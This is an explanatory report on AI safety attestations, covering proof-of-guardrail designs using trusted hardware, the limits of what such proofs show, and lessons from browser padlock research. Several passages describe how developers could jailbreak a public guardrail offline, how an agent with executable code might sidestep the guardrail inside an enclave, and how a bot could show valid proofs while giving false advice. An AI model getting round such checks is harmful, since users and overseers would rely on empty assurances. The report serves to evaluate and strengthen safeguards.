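# Whether ordinary users will check AI safety attestations

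## What an AI safety attestation proves and what checking one involves

An AI safety attestation is signed evidence that a claim about an AI system's safety measures is true. The claim may be about a whole company, for instance that it follows a recognised procedure for managing AI risks, or about a single reply, for instance that a particular filter program ran before the reply was sent. The second kind of attestation is new and relies on cryptography and special features of computer chips. In principle, anyone who receives the reply can check it without trusting the company that sent it. How many people will do so, and who might do it for them, depends a good deal on what checking involves.

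Suppose someone with $20,000 in savings asks a chatbot on Telegram whether to put all of it into a newly launched crypto token. The bot advises against it, and a badge under the answer reads "safety verified". *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates its system with almost exactly this conversation, except that the bot attaches a block of technical data instead of a badge.

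The badge alone proves nothing, since any developer can draw one. To be meaningful, it must be backed by something a person or a program could test, such as a certificate about the organisation that runs the bot, an attestation about the model or its test results, or a proof about the individual answer.

### Three kinds of claim

To certify an organisation, an outside auditor examines how it works and signs a statement that its procedures meet some standard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes several such certificates, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists them in a survey of what large AI vendors offer that a regulator could use. They include SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The investor could look up such a certificate and confirm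 that it is current, but it doesn't show which model wrote the answer or whether the answer was run through any filter.

An attestation about a model links a score on a particular safety test to that model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Researchers have shown how to produce one, for instance with attestable audits, which run the test on protected hardware so that outsiders can confirm the score. Commercial practice lags behind this research. Ansari found in documentation from May 2026 that Amazon, OpenAI and Google all had tools for evaluating models but that none of them signed the results, so a reader has to trust the developer about the score.

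Even with a signed score, the investor could not tell whether the model that took the test was the one that answered on Telegram. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* that the workshop's participants gave this gap considerable attention. Proof of which model version is running would let an auditor or a user check whether the outside evaluations still apply to it.

A per-response proof is an attestation tied to one reply, and it shows which code handled that reply. Unlike a certificate or a test score, it applies directly to the words the investor is reading. It also requires far more checking, because a new proof comes with each answer and a regular user gets thousands of answers. By comparison, a company renews its certificates every year or every few years, and a test result lasts until the next version of the model.

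### Hashes, signatures and HTTPS

Attestations rely mainly on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Users can therefore check whether two copies of a large program are identical by comparing a few dozen characters.

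A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs documents with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone else can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the document has not changed since it was signed. The weak point is knowing who owns the public key. People usually rely on a chain, in which a party they already trust signs a statement that a key belongs to someone they do not know.

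Web browsers rely on such chains when they open an HTTPS (encrypted) address. The site sends a certificate, a short file that links the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who controls a website's name, has signed that file, usually through an intermediate certificate. The browser follows the signatures up to an authority on its built-in list, compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address bar, and makes the site prove that it holds the matching private key. This takes a fraction of a second and the user does nothing. The user then has an encrypted connection to whoever controls that name. This guarantees less than people may assume, because a swindler who registers a plausible name can get a valid certificate for it.

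### Hardware that reports what it is running

A certificate identifies the owner of a server but not the software on it. To identify the software, the designs considered here use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that runs code its operator cannot secretly alter. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions, and cloud companies rent them out. A running TEE is also called an enclave. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so the cloud company's administrators, who can normally read anything on their machines, see only scrambled data. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

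The enclave can also give evidence of its own contents. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, the hardware hashes it to produce a measurement, a fingerprint of the code in the enclave. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and sends it to a distant party. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the general form of the recipient's checks. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, whose role is like that of a certificate authority on the web. The measurement must match a reference value that the recipient trusts. The statement must also contain a random number that the recipient has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

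Plain remote attestation shows which software a machine has loaded, but, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out, it guarantees nothing about what the machine computes afterwards. For the Telegram bot, this means it can show that a filter is loaded on the server, but not that the filter handled a particular reply. To show that, the signed statement has to include the reply itself in some form.

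### Proof-of-guardrail, step by step

Jin and colleagues, who work at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, set out to build a system that proves an agent (an AI system that plans and uses tools) ran a public guardrail, while keeping the agent itself private. A guardrail is a program that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks what breaks its rules. A developer could advertise a well-known public guardrail but skip it, misconfigure it or run a weakened copy, and users could not tell because they see only the replies. The developer could publish the whole agent to show that the guardrail ran, but the agent's prompts and settings are trade secrets.

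It works like this:

1. The developer starts a public wrapper program, *f*, inside a TEE. The wrapper contains the guardrail *g* and its settings. The hardware hashes *f* as it loads, and that hash is the measurement *m*.
2. Only now does the developer load the private agent, *A*. Because *A* arrives after the measurement, as secret input, *m* does not depend on it and outsiders learn nothing about it. The wrapper sits between the agent and the world, so the user's messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls all pass through the guardrail.
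3. A user sends a question, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a reply, *r*.
4. The wrapper computes a commitment, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), a fingerprint of this question together with this reply. It hands *d* to the hardware, which puts *m* and *d* into one document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot reach.
5. The user receives the reply and the signed document.

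The verifier, the person or software checking the attestation, then runs three tests without needing to contact the developer. Jin and colleagues checked whether the tests work by tampering with each thing the tests protect.

| Test | What the verifier compares | Simulated tampering | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | The document's signature with the hardware platform's published certificate | One random byte of the document changed | 100 of 100 |
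| Expected measurement | *m* with the hash of the public wrapper program | One line of the guardrail's code changed | 10 of 10 |
| Matching hash | *d* with a fresh hash of the question and reply | The reply changed before the user sees it | 100 of 100 |

The tests depend on one another. A valid signature shows that genuine hardware produced the document, so *m* is the hash of whatever program ran. If *m* also equals the hash of the public wrapper, then the wrapper ran, and anyone can read in its source code that it screens the reply before computing *d*. Without that match, *d* would be worthless, because a different program could have hashed any text its author chose. The perfect detection scores are expected if the cryptography is sound. They confirm that the implementation works, but they don't measure how well it would withstand someone attacking the hardware or looking for flaws in the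 wrapper.

The trial system ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the TEE. Running inside the enclave slowed the system by 25 to 38 per cent, depending on the task. In the test with toxic chat messages, writing a reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and screening took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Jin and colleagues put the average slowdown at 34 per cent, which equals the mean of the two toxic-chat figures; the slowdowns in their fact-checking test were somewhat lower. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds.

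Money is the bigger burden for a small developer. The enclave needed a machine that cost 19 cents an hour, mainly because the guardrail and a small operating system all have to fit in memory. An ordinary machine at about 1 cent an hour would have run the same agent. The cost per proof has more room to fall. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how one hardware attestation can cover a batch of records, or can certify a signing key inside the TEE once, after which the key signs each later result at little cost.

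### The test and the judgement

Software could take five milliseconds to check an attestation on every reply without anyone noticing. But the check only compares strings, so the software must know in advance what the measurement should be.

On the web, the user supplies the expected value without thinking about it, by typing or choosing an address, and most people can recognise the name of their bank. The measurement in the Telegram demonstration is a string of 96 characters that users can't recognise, so they need another way to get the expected value. A user can derive it by building the software from its source code and hashing the result, provided that the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields exactly the same program. Or, as *Double Blind Evals* suggests for audits of AI models, the user can rely on a value published by an auditor or another party who has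 rebuilt the software. A single honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program by reporting a different value.

Rebuilding the published code and comparing hashes shows that it is the code being run, but somebody still has to read it to check that the wrapper cannot be sidestepped, that the guardrail catches what it should, and that its settings are not so lax that it rarely blocks anything. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) separates these tasks in its proposal for making AI providers' hidden filtering visible. The system commits to a hash of the active filtering policy, and authorised auditors separately evaluate whether the attested set-up matches the policy that the provider has declared. Bicakci makes the same distinction in proposing attestation for public agencies that use an AI model to help score grant applications. An applicant could confirm that the declared model and scoring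 rules processed the unaltered application, but assessing whether the score was fair would still require model audits, bias analyses and human reviewers.

Jin and colleagues recommend that verifiers insist on proofs for "best-practice" open-source guardrails, and that the community determine what counts as best practice through research, shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break the filters. They expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement rather than evaluate a guardrail from its code, but they ran no study with users to test this. Relying on the community is somewhat at odds with their starting point, since they designed the system for settings where, in their view, no universally trusted auditor exists. The system removes the need to trust an auditor about whether the guardrail ran, but it does not reduce the need to trust someone about whether the guardrail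 is any good.

The investor on Telegram could not easily do even the mechanical part by hand. The demonstration bot follows its advice with a line reading "tee_verified: true", the measurement, a hash of the answer, and instructions to recompute that hash and check Amazon's signature with Amazon's own tools. The full document is more than 6,000 characters long, and the bot sends it only if the user types a special command. The bot writes the "tee_verified: true" line itself, and a bot with no TEE could write the same line.

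The demonstration also leaves the question *x* out of the hash, which the design allows, so nothing in the hash would prevent a bot from reusing a signed answer under a different question. In the printed conversation, the attested text opens with "No. Do not put the whole", while the reply shown to the user opens with "No. You should not put the entire". Perhaps somebody edited the example for publication, but the wording can also change in use, because the bot sends its intended answer to the attestation tool before writing its message. A user who hashed the displayed reply would then get a mismatch even from an honest bot, and could not distinguish it from fraud.

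### What a valid proof leaves open

If everything matches and the measured code contains a guardrail the community recommends, the investor knows that the guardrail ran. How useful that is depends on how good the guardrail is. The experiment used a mediocre one, Llama Guard 3, a filter model that Meta released in 2024. On the test messages, its precision for unsafe material was 0.59, so about four in ten of its alarms were false, and its recall was 0.54, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe messages. A reply with a flawless proof might well be an unsafe one that the filter missed. These figures are for one ageing filter on one set of messages, and the proof mechanism would work unchanged with a better filter.

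Jin and colleagues also tried Loki, an open-source program that picks out the factual claims in a reply and searches the web to verify them. It caught 81 per cent of the false claims, and 71 per cent of the claims it marked as false were false. Advice to buy a token can be terrible even if every factual statement in it is true, though checking those statements seems closer to what an investor needs than the other program's check. Readers who see "Safety verified" under financial advice may think the advice itself has been assessed, which neither program does.

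Users can only check a measurement if the guardrail's code is public, which also lets a dishonest developer run a copy privately and reword their agent's output until harmful replies get through (jailbreaking). The paper gives the example of a financial news bot that presents valid proofs while giving its readers false advice. Jin and colleagues warn repeatedly that advertising such a proof as proof of safety would mislead people.

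The measurement does not cover the private agent. If the agent includes executable code and the wrapper has a flaw, the agent might also bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the enclave. The suggested remedy is to let developers load only prompts and similar text, which removes most of the risk but limits what they can build.

The enclave in the experiment held the wrapper, while all the AI models, including Llama Guard, ran elsewhere and answered over the internet. The attestation therefore covers the instruction to consult Llama Guard, but the user has to trust that the service actually ran Llama Guard. The wrapper can at least make sure that it reaches the genuine service.

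Cryptographers are taking a different approach to that last part. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that people who query a model today cannot check that the answer came from the model the developer names. The company's prototype, FlashProve, attaches to each reply a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights and does not depend on trusted hardware. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for an open model with 400 billion parameters, generating the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Each request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) comes with about 19 megabytes of proof, which an ordinary processor needs about 17 seconds to check. This is a large improvement on the only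 earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, but a person in a chat would still notice a 17-second delay, unlike one of 5 milliseconds. Applied to a filter model, a proof of this kind could show that the genuine filter did the screening, but it could not make the filter more accurate.

Finally, attested code can have ordinary bugs. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports 28 issues in the system WhatsApp built to process private messages with AI inside TEEs. Eight were high-severity and could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. The auditors' first lesson was never to trust data outside the measurement, because an attacker can change it and the fingerprint will still match. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes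 a November 2026 break-in at a smaller provider where the hardware worked correctly but the software running inside it was flawed. A verifier comparing measurements would have seen nothing wrong, because the provider had published that same flawed program.

### How far such proofs had spread by late 2026

Proofs that a guardrail ran are hardly available at all. Ansari's survey covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, none of which offered a certificate for each output. The closest thing was a signature that Anthropic and Google put on a model's intermediate reasoning. The provider uses it to recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back, but outsiders can't use it to verify anything. None of the four let customers of its AI services obtain a TEE attestation for the model they were using, although Google and Amazon both rented out the hardware for it. Ansari attributes this to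 product decisions, not missing technology.

Some of this has changed since the documentation of May 2026. In September the Canadian company Cohere announced that its service for businesses would process customers' data in a form that Cohere cannot read. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to open the code so that independent auditors can confirm this. On 25 November OpenAI began testing a similar feature, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. It is testing the feature in what it calls "attested confidential environments", according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The feature is an alpha version with no published price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also uses attested servers to handle AI requests from Apple devices.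 Several small providers sell attested inference as their main attraction, but Miller estimates that they handle 0.5 per cent or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many model providers.

All of these products make promises about privacy, covering who can read the data and, in some cases, which model processes it. An attestation that the provider's staff cannot read a conversation is not evidence that a safety filter checked it. However, privacy and safety attestations can use much the same technology, and some people want to use it for both. OpenAI's package for businesses includes automated safety reviews that let the company's staff complete a check without seeing the content. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues that remote attestation can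 support strong guardrails and describes the field as an "open area of exploration".

Academic prototypes go further. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system whose attestations let a verifier conclude that an agent's proposed action went through every applicable guard and that the tool ran only if all of them passed. Proof-of-guardrail consists of published code and the Telegram bot.

The closest thing to the investor's badge in an actual product comes from Brave, whose web browser has a built-in AI assistant called Leo. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* explains that users of a test version of the browser can pick a model labeled "Verifiably Private with NEAR AI TEE". The attestation behind the label covers whether the hardware is genuine and which version of the code runs on it. In this first stage, Brave does the verification itself and users see only the label.

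## What the browser padlock taught about passive safety signs

The label Brave's users see is a passive indicator, a sign that stays on the screen without interrupting anyone. Probably the best-studied passive indicator is the padlock that web browsers began showing beside the addresses of HTTPS sites in the 1990s. Like a badge reading "guardrail verified", the padlock showed the result of a cryptographic check that software had already done. It meant only that the connection was encrypted, so users couldn't infer from it that the site's owner was honest.

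However strong the cryptography behind it, a sign like this protects people only if they see it, know what it covers, notice when it is missing and then act differently. Over nearly twenty years, researchers tested each of these steps on the padlock and related signs, with methods ranging from laboratory eye tracking to an experiment in Chrome with millions of users.

### Who looks at the padlock

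Whalen and Inkpen (2005), in *Gathering evidence*, tracked participants' eyes during online transactions and found that they commonly looked at the browser padlock but almost never clicked on it. Participants rarely used the information in the site's certificate, and they stopped looking for security information altogether once they had signed in.

Whalen and Inkpen called their study preliminary, and it probably overstates how often people look at the padlock. According to *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015), the study's main result was that two thirds of users looked at the lock when the researchers had prompted them to be security-conscious. Alsharnouby and colleagues prompted their own 21 participants even more explicitly. They explained phishing (luring people to a fake site to steal their passwords or bank details), showed each person 24 websites, and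 asked which were fake. The participants caught only 53 per cent of the phishing sites and spent very little time looking at the browser's security indicators compared with the page's content.

People who looked longer at the browser's own part of the window were better at spotting fake sites, which is some evidence that attention helps. But that part of the window also shows the site's address, and a wrong address reveals a fake, so the padlock may have contributed nothing.

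A badge under a chatbot's reply has one advantage over the padlock, which is that people are already reading that part of the screen. But the bot's developer controls what appears there. Browser makers put the padlock in the frame around the page because websites cannot draw in the frame. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier phishing study by Dhamija and colleagues in which several people thought a lock icon mattered more inside the page than in the browser's frame. They were wrong, since any website can paste in a picture of a lock, just as the Telegram bot could write "tee_verified: true" without having a TEE.

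Whalen and Inkpen's participants stopped looking for security signs once they had signed in, which is also a problem for per-response proofs. Most of the badges would appear after a user has settled into a conversation and is in much the same position.

### What people think it means

Two thirds of people look at a small icon in the corner of a window when they have security in mind, so one could argue that a well-placed badge should attract at least as much attention. But people can look at a sign without knowing what it covers.

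Felt and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, built a Chrome extension that asked people about the symbol beside the address of a page they had just opened. Of the 733 people who answered about the green lock, almost all associated it with security. Forty per cent mentioned the network connection, 13 per cent mentioned the site's identity, and 36 per cent spoke of security or safety in general. Only about 3 per cent wrote that the lock vouched for the site's trustworthiness. The volunteers came mostly from technology news sites and Chrome's own store, and 90 per cent were men. Felt and colleagues regarded the results as an upper limit on what Chrome users overall understood. Answers such as "the website is secure" could also reflect either a correct or a mistaken understanding.

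The 596 people who answered about the symbol for an unencrypted page, a small white sheet of paper, did much worse. About a fifth correctly wrote that the page or connection was not secure. Nine per cent thought the symbol had to do with the site's logo, and a few thought it meant that the page was secure.

The team then tried to design better icons. They drew eight shapes in five colours and asked 1,000 people to choose between pairs of them, but no icon was a clear winner for any level of security. They kept the green lock, partly because browsers had already taught people to look for it. They also tested words to put beside the icons on 6,462 people. When the word beside the lock was "https", 23 per cent said they would feel "not at all safe" about the website, compared with 12 per cent when it was "Secure". Chrome adopted the new icons and for a time also showed the word "Secure". In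 hindsight, the question was an odd way to choose a label for the lock, because it asked how safe people felt about the website, and the lock covers only the connection to it.

Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark measured this confusion in *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), a survey of 1,880 American adults who used Chrome. All respondents saw the padlock and ticked what they thought it meant from a list. Seventy per cent correctly ticked that the connection to the website is secure, but 74 per cent ticked that the website itself is secure, and 51 per cent that it is safe to enter data there. Only 11 per cent expected connection security alone. Fifty-nine per cent expected it along with other protections, and the remaining 30 per cent expected only other protections, such as protection from phishing.

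Most of the 89 per cent whom the researchers counted as having misconceptions knew the padlock's narrow meaning but thought it meant more. A list of plausible options encourages people to tick several, which may have inflated that figure. But a British survey found an even lower share of correct answers. In *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, Carroll reports that 463 people answered a question about the padlock's meaning. Sixty-three per cent knew or thought they knew, but only 7 per cent gave the correct meaning. Others thought it marked a site that was "genuine", or free of viruses.

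Paying attention to the padlock can make things worse for people who misread it. In the American survey, among respondents who mentioned the padlock when judging an online shop, 88 per cent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of those who understood it. The researchers also cite a phishing experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered their passwords on fake sites when signs of HTTPS were present. Getting more people to look at the padlock would not have fixed this and might have harmed some of them.

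Readers could easily make the same mistake with a "guardrail verified" badge, taking it to mean that the reply is correct or that the developer is honest, when it shows only that a named filter ran on the reply. If people read the badge as Americans read the padlock, about one in ten would take it to mean only what it proves. The share may differ somewhat because, unlike a padlock, a badge has room for words. But people use "verified" to say that a statement is true, and this badge would appear directly under a statement.

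### When the sign is missing

A padlock can reveal an attack only by its absence, so users have to notice that it is missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether 67 customers of one bank would notice. Some played a role and used test accounts, while 28 used their own accounts. Each person sat alone at a laptop and logged in several times to do small tasks, such as checking whether the number of pennies in the account balance was odd or even.

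The researchers first removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser window. All 63 participants whose actions they could confirm still typed in their passwords, including 27 who were using their own accounts. None of them mentioned the missing signs when asked about difficulties with the task. Ignorance does not fully explain this, because three participants knew about the padlock but had not noticed it was gone. They brought up the signs only later, while explaining their reactions to something else.

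Next the researchers removed a more personal sign, a picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank displayed above the password box at every login. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in if the picture was missing. The researchers replaced it with a notice that the feature was being upgraded, with the word "maintenance" misspelt. Of the 25 people using their own accounts whose behaviour could be confirmed, 23 logged in anyway. A full-page warning then stopped many more people, but it interrupted them, so it was not a passive sign.

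Most participants were students using a university computer for a study with the university's name on it, which may have put them at ease. Three people refused to take part because of privacy concerns, and they might have been more careful. The bank's instructions about the picture may also have drawn attention away from the padlock. Still, none of the 63 people reacted, so the sample would have to be very unusual for the true rate to be high.

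One participant in the study also reported ignoring the browser's warning page because the right picture appeared afterwards, an effect nobody had intended. Bank of America had told its customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that they were at the bank's real site. A user who has learned to rely on a "guardrail verified" badge might likewise dismiss better evidence that a bot is harmful.

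The 2022 survey seems at first to contradict the bank study. Before asking what the padlock meant, von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed people a picture of an unfamiliar online shop in a desktop or phone browser window, depending on which they normally used. They randomly assigned each person to see the padlock in its usual place, a "tune" icon instead (two sliders that usually stand for settings), or no icon. Participants rated the shop, explained their ratings, and said whether they would probably continue with an order. They then saw the panel that Chrome opens when a user clicks the icon, with a statement that the connection was secure, and rated the shop again.

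| Sign beside the address | Would continue | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it | The same group after seeing the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 94% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 23% | 21% | 78% |
| No icon | 50% | 26% | 17% | 78% |

The shop apparently lost a third of its customers when the padlock was removed, but almost all of that effect came from the quarter of people who noticed. Among those who did not mention the padlock, 63 per cent would have continued with it there and 61 per cent without any icon. Most people judged the shop by its looks and content. One wrote that it looked "professional enough to have adequate security".

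Even a quarter is probably too high for ordinary browsing. The survey's participants had instructions to assess the shop's trustworthiness and security, whereas the bank's customers were thinking about pennies and statement dates. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who are simply browsing are less likely to consider the icon or consciously decide whether to trust a site. The survey's participants were also considering an imaginary purchase from an unfamiliar shop, so they lost nothing by abandoning it.

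The last column of the table is the most troubling. It shows that most of the people who had noticed the missing padlock and wanted to leave changed their minds after reading a panel about the connection. The researchers see this as a reason to put security information in such panels, where there is room to explain it. But these people may also have repeated the padlock mistake, because the panel contained nothing about whether the shop would deliver the goods. An AI product that put the details of a guardrail proof behind a click could reassure its users in the same way.

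A missing guardrail badge would be harder to notice than a missing padlock. Such proofs are so rare that a dishonest developer could leave the badge off and the bot would look like nearly every other bot. If users came to expect a badge, the developer could copy the trick from the bank study and display a note that verification is temporarily unavailable.

### The company name in the address bar

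The padlock's defenders could argue that it failed because it gave users too little information, and browsers once tried a more informative sign. Organisations could pay extra for an extended-validation (EV) certificate, and they still can. Before issuing one, a certificate authority spends days or weeks investigating the organisation behind a website to confirm that it is an established legal entity. Browsers used to display that organisation's legal name next to the web address so that customers could see who ran the site. In theory, visitors to a fake site would notice that the name was missing.

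In January 2019 Google hid the company name shown on EV sites from 1 per cent of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1 per cent who could still see it. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports two weeks of data from millions of installations in each group. Visitors to EV sites submitted forms on 43.5 per cent of page visits whether or not they could see the name. When Chrome offered to fill in a saved credit card, they accepted 55.5 per cent of the time with the name and 55.9 per cent without it. Both groups also stayed about as long, left about as often and downloaded about as much.

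The researchers did find two differences. People who saw the name opened Chrome's information panel on 0.25 per cent of page loads, compared with 0.02 per cent for the others, but they did hardly anything more once inside it. Some may have been curious, and others may have clicked the large target by accident. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, one showed a significant fall in visits when the name was hidden, after correction for the number of comparisons.

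An advantage of this experiment over the surveys is that nobody asked the users to think about security. However, the sites were genuine and their addresses were correct, so users who carried on without the company name made no mistake. Thompson and colleagues argue that a perfect copy of a site would look the same to its victims. They concede that a missing name might matter more alongside other suspicious details, and that Chrome could not detect whether a wary user had entered a throwaway password.

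Their surveys, in which something really was wrong, had similar results. In one, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, and some versions showed the country code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil beside the company name. The wrong codes made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. No more than 8 per cent in any group mentioned the code, and one person who did thought the page "seems legit". In another survey, 1,180 people saw a Google login page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, a service for shortening web addresses. None of the seven ways of displaying the address helped, and 85 per cent of people identified the site as Google.

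The company name could fool even a user who read it carefully. Thompson and colleagues describe how one researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". Another obtained one for "Stripe, Inc.", which had the same name as the well-known payments firm but was registered in a different American state. Both certificates were valid. Similarly, a developer could write a weak filter, name it "Safety Verified", publish its code and attach to every reply a valid proof that it ran. An app could prevent this by accepting only guardrails on an approved list, but then the protection would come from the list, and the user would not need to read the name.

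Acting on a missing guardrail badge would also inconvenience users. The investor with $20,000, who already has an answer, would have to discard it and look for one of the few bots that offer proofs.

### Why Chrome dropped the padlock

Thompson and colleagues concluded that browsers should interrupt people when something is wrong and rely less on signs that everything is fine. Their conference slides illustrated the choice with two dashboard lights, labeled "check engine" and "engine OK". Drivers are used to the first, and few would notice if the second went out.

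Chrome had removed other security signs before it retired the padlock. Security researcher Helme's post on the padlock's retirement, *It's been a really long time coming, but, the end is finally*, lists among them the word "Secure", the green colour and the special display for EV certificates. In September 2023 Google replaced the padlock with the tune icon on desktop computers and Android phones, and removed it entirely on iPhones, where tapping it did nothing.

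Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gives two reasons for dropping the padlock. The first was that encryption had become ordinary. Only 14 per cent of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS in 2013, but by 2023 over 95 per cent of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it. People have little reason to look at a sign that appears on almost every page. The second was that people took the padlock to mean a site was trustworthy, though nearly all phishing sites had one. iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* quotes the FBI's 2019 advice to the public not to trust a site "just because it has a lock icon".

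An ordinary certificate confirms only who controls a site's name, so the phishing sites got theirs without breaking or forging anything. Developers who have found ways past a public filter could use guardrail proofs the same way. As long as such proofs are rare and hard to produce, a badge might have some value as a sign of a developer who makes an effort. It would lose that value as proofs became easier to produce, much as the padlock did.

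When Google tested the new tune icon in Chrome, users opened the panel behind it more often than before and did not seem confused. In the 2022 survey, however, only 40 per cent clicked on the tune icon to learn more about the shop, compared with 50 per cent for the padlock. The two results are compatible because the survey asked where people would look for information about trustworthiness, whereas Chrome users may have opened the panel for other reasons, such as changing a site's permissions.

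Chrome no longer shows the padlock, but it still checks certificates and marks unencrypted pages as not secure. The warning works because unencrypted pages are now rare enough for it to stand out. An AI app could likewise leave replies with a valid proof unmarked and flag all the others, but in late 2026 it would have to flag nearly every reply.

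## How people respond to assurances about AI systems

A few studies examine assurances that resemble AI safety badges more closely than the padlock does. Researchers told participants that an AI product ran on protected hardware, that experts had reviewed it, or where an answer came from. Most then asked how much participants trusted the product. A few also recorded whether participants checked what they had been told, and very few participants did.

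### Comfort after hearing about a review

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three levels of review because remote attestation cannot reveal flaws or hidden back doors in the attested program. At the first level, the company's own experts inspect the code and sign a statement endorsing the finished program. At the second, the company also gives access to outside reviewers, such as auditors and regulators. At the third, the company publishes the code so that anyone can review it. The reviewers' signed statements go into a transparency log, a public, append-only record that outsiders can check for entries that should not be there.

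The researchers tested whether these levels would make ordinary people more trusting. Between August and November 2024 they recruited 817 people online and analysed the answers of 758. Each participant watched a video about TEEs, answered questions about it, and then read about six imaginary virtual assistants. Each assistant required a different type of personal data, such as bank details or medical records. Participants also read a randomly chosen sentence stating who had reviewed the assistant's system: the developer's own experts, outside experts with the developer's permission, the wider community of software engineers, or nobody. They then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how comfortable they would feel using the assistant and how confident they were that it would keep their data safe.

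The first half of the participants got a short explanation that compared the system to a safe whose keypad might secretly record the owner's PIN. Their answers revealed some misunderstandings, so the researchers wrote a version about a minute longer for the second half. The longer version explained how such systems can fail and stressed that all reviewers have the same access.

| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
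|---|---|---|
| Questions to test understanding | 3, true or false | 10, multiple choice |
| Lowest average comfort | No review | No review |
| Highest average comfort | Authorised outside experts | Wider community |
| Community compared with authorised experts | Preferred about equally often | Three quarters preferred the community |
| Thought reviewers could see or alter users' data | 18% | 6% |

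When participants explained their ratings, 60 per cent of the informative answers were about impartiality. Many thought that a company's own staff had a conflict of interest or might give in to pressure from their employer, though a few thought that insiders would understand the app best. Financial data was an exception to the general ranking, as people who had heard the long explanation preferred authorised experts to the community.

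The misunderstanding about users' data is surprising because the short video ended with a reminder that reviewers do not see it, and one of the three test questions covered that point. Someone who believes that reviewers can read personal data will naturally be wary of letting the whole software community review an app. A longer explanation seems to help, but its length was not the only difference between the two halves of the participants. They took part one after the other, and the researchers also changed how they described the authorised experts, because "exclusive access to the code" had made some people think that these experts saw more than the others.

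The comfort ratings probably exaggerate how much a review would matter in everyday use. Participants compared reviewed and unreviewed apps within a few minutes, just after watching a video about why reviews are useful. Those who got the long version were also told that transparency is a way to build confidence, and were then tested on it. An attentive participant could easily guess which apps were supposed to score higher.

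The researchers measured how comfortable people said they were after being told of a review. They did not ask anyone to verify anything, and no participant encountered a failed or false attestation. The study therefore tested only the sentence announcing the review, which a dishonest developer could also write. The framework requires the user, or software acting for the user, to find the endorsement in the log, compare hashes and check the reviewers' signatures. The paper acknowledges that this may be impractical for users and suggests that they delegate much of it to independent monitors.

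### Half of people trust an unexplained acronym

McCall, Carreira and colleagues surveyed 966 Americans between January and May 2024 for *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026). Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart-home device that would collect their personal data, and read that a trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect it. The first of two surveys compared twelve explanations of what a TEE is. The choice of explanation had almost no effect on people's willingness to take part or buy. About a fifth were definitely willing in each scenario, and just over half were possibly willing.

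The two studies varied different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the comfort ratings for the imaginary assistants. All of McCall and colleagues' scenarios included a TEE, and each participant saw only one explanation, so no participant compared a protected product with an unprotected one. Many participants also worried about things a TEE does not prevent, such as the company selling their data.

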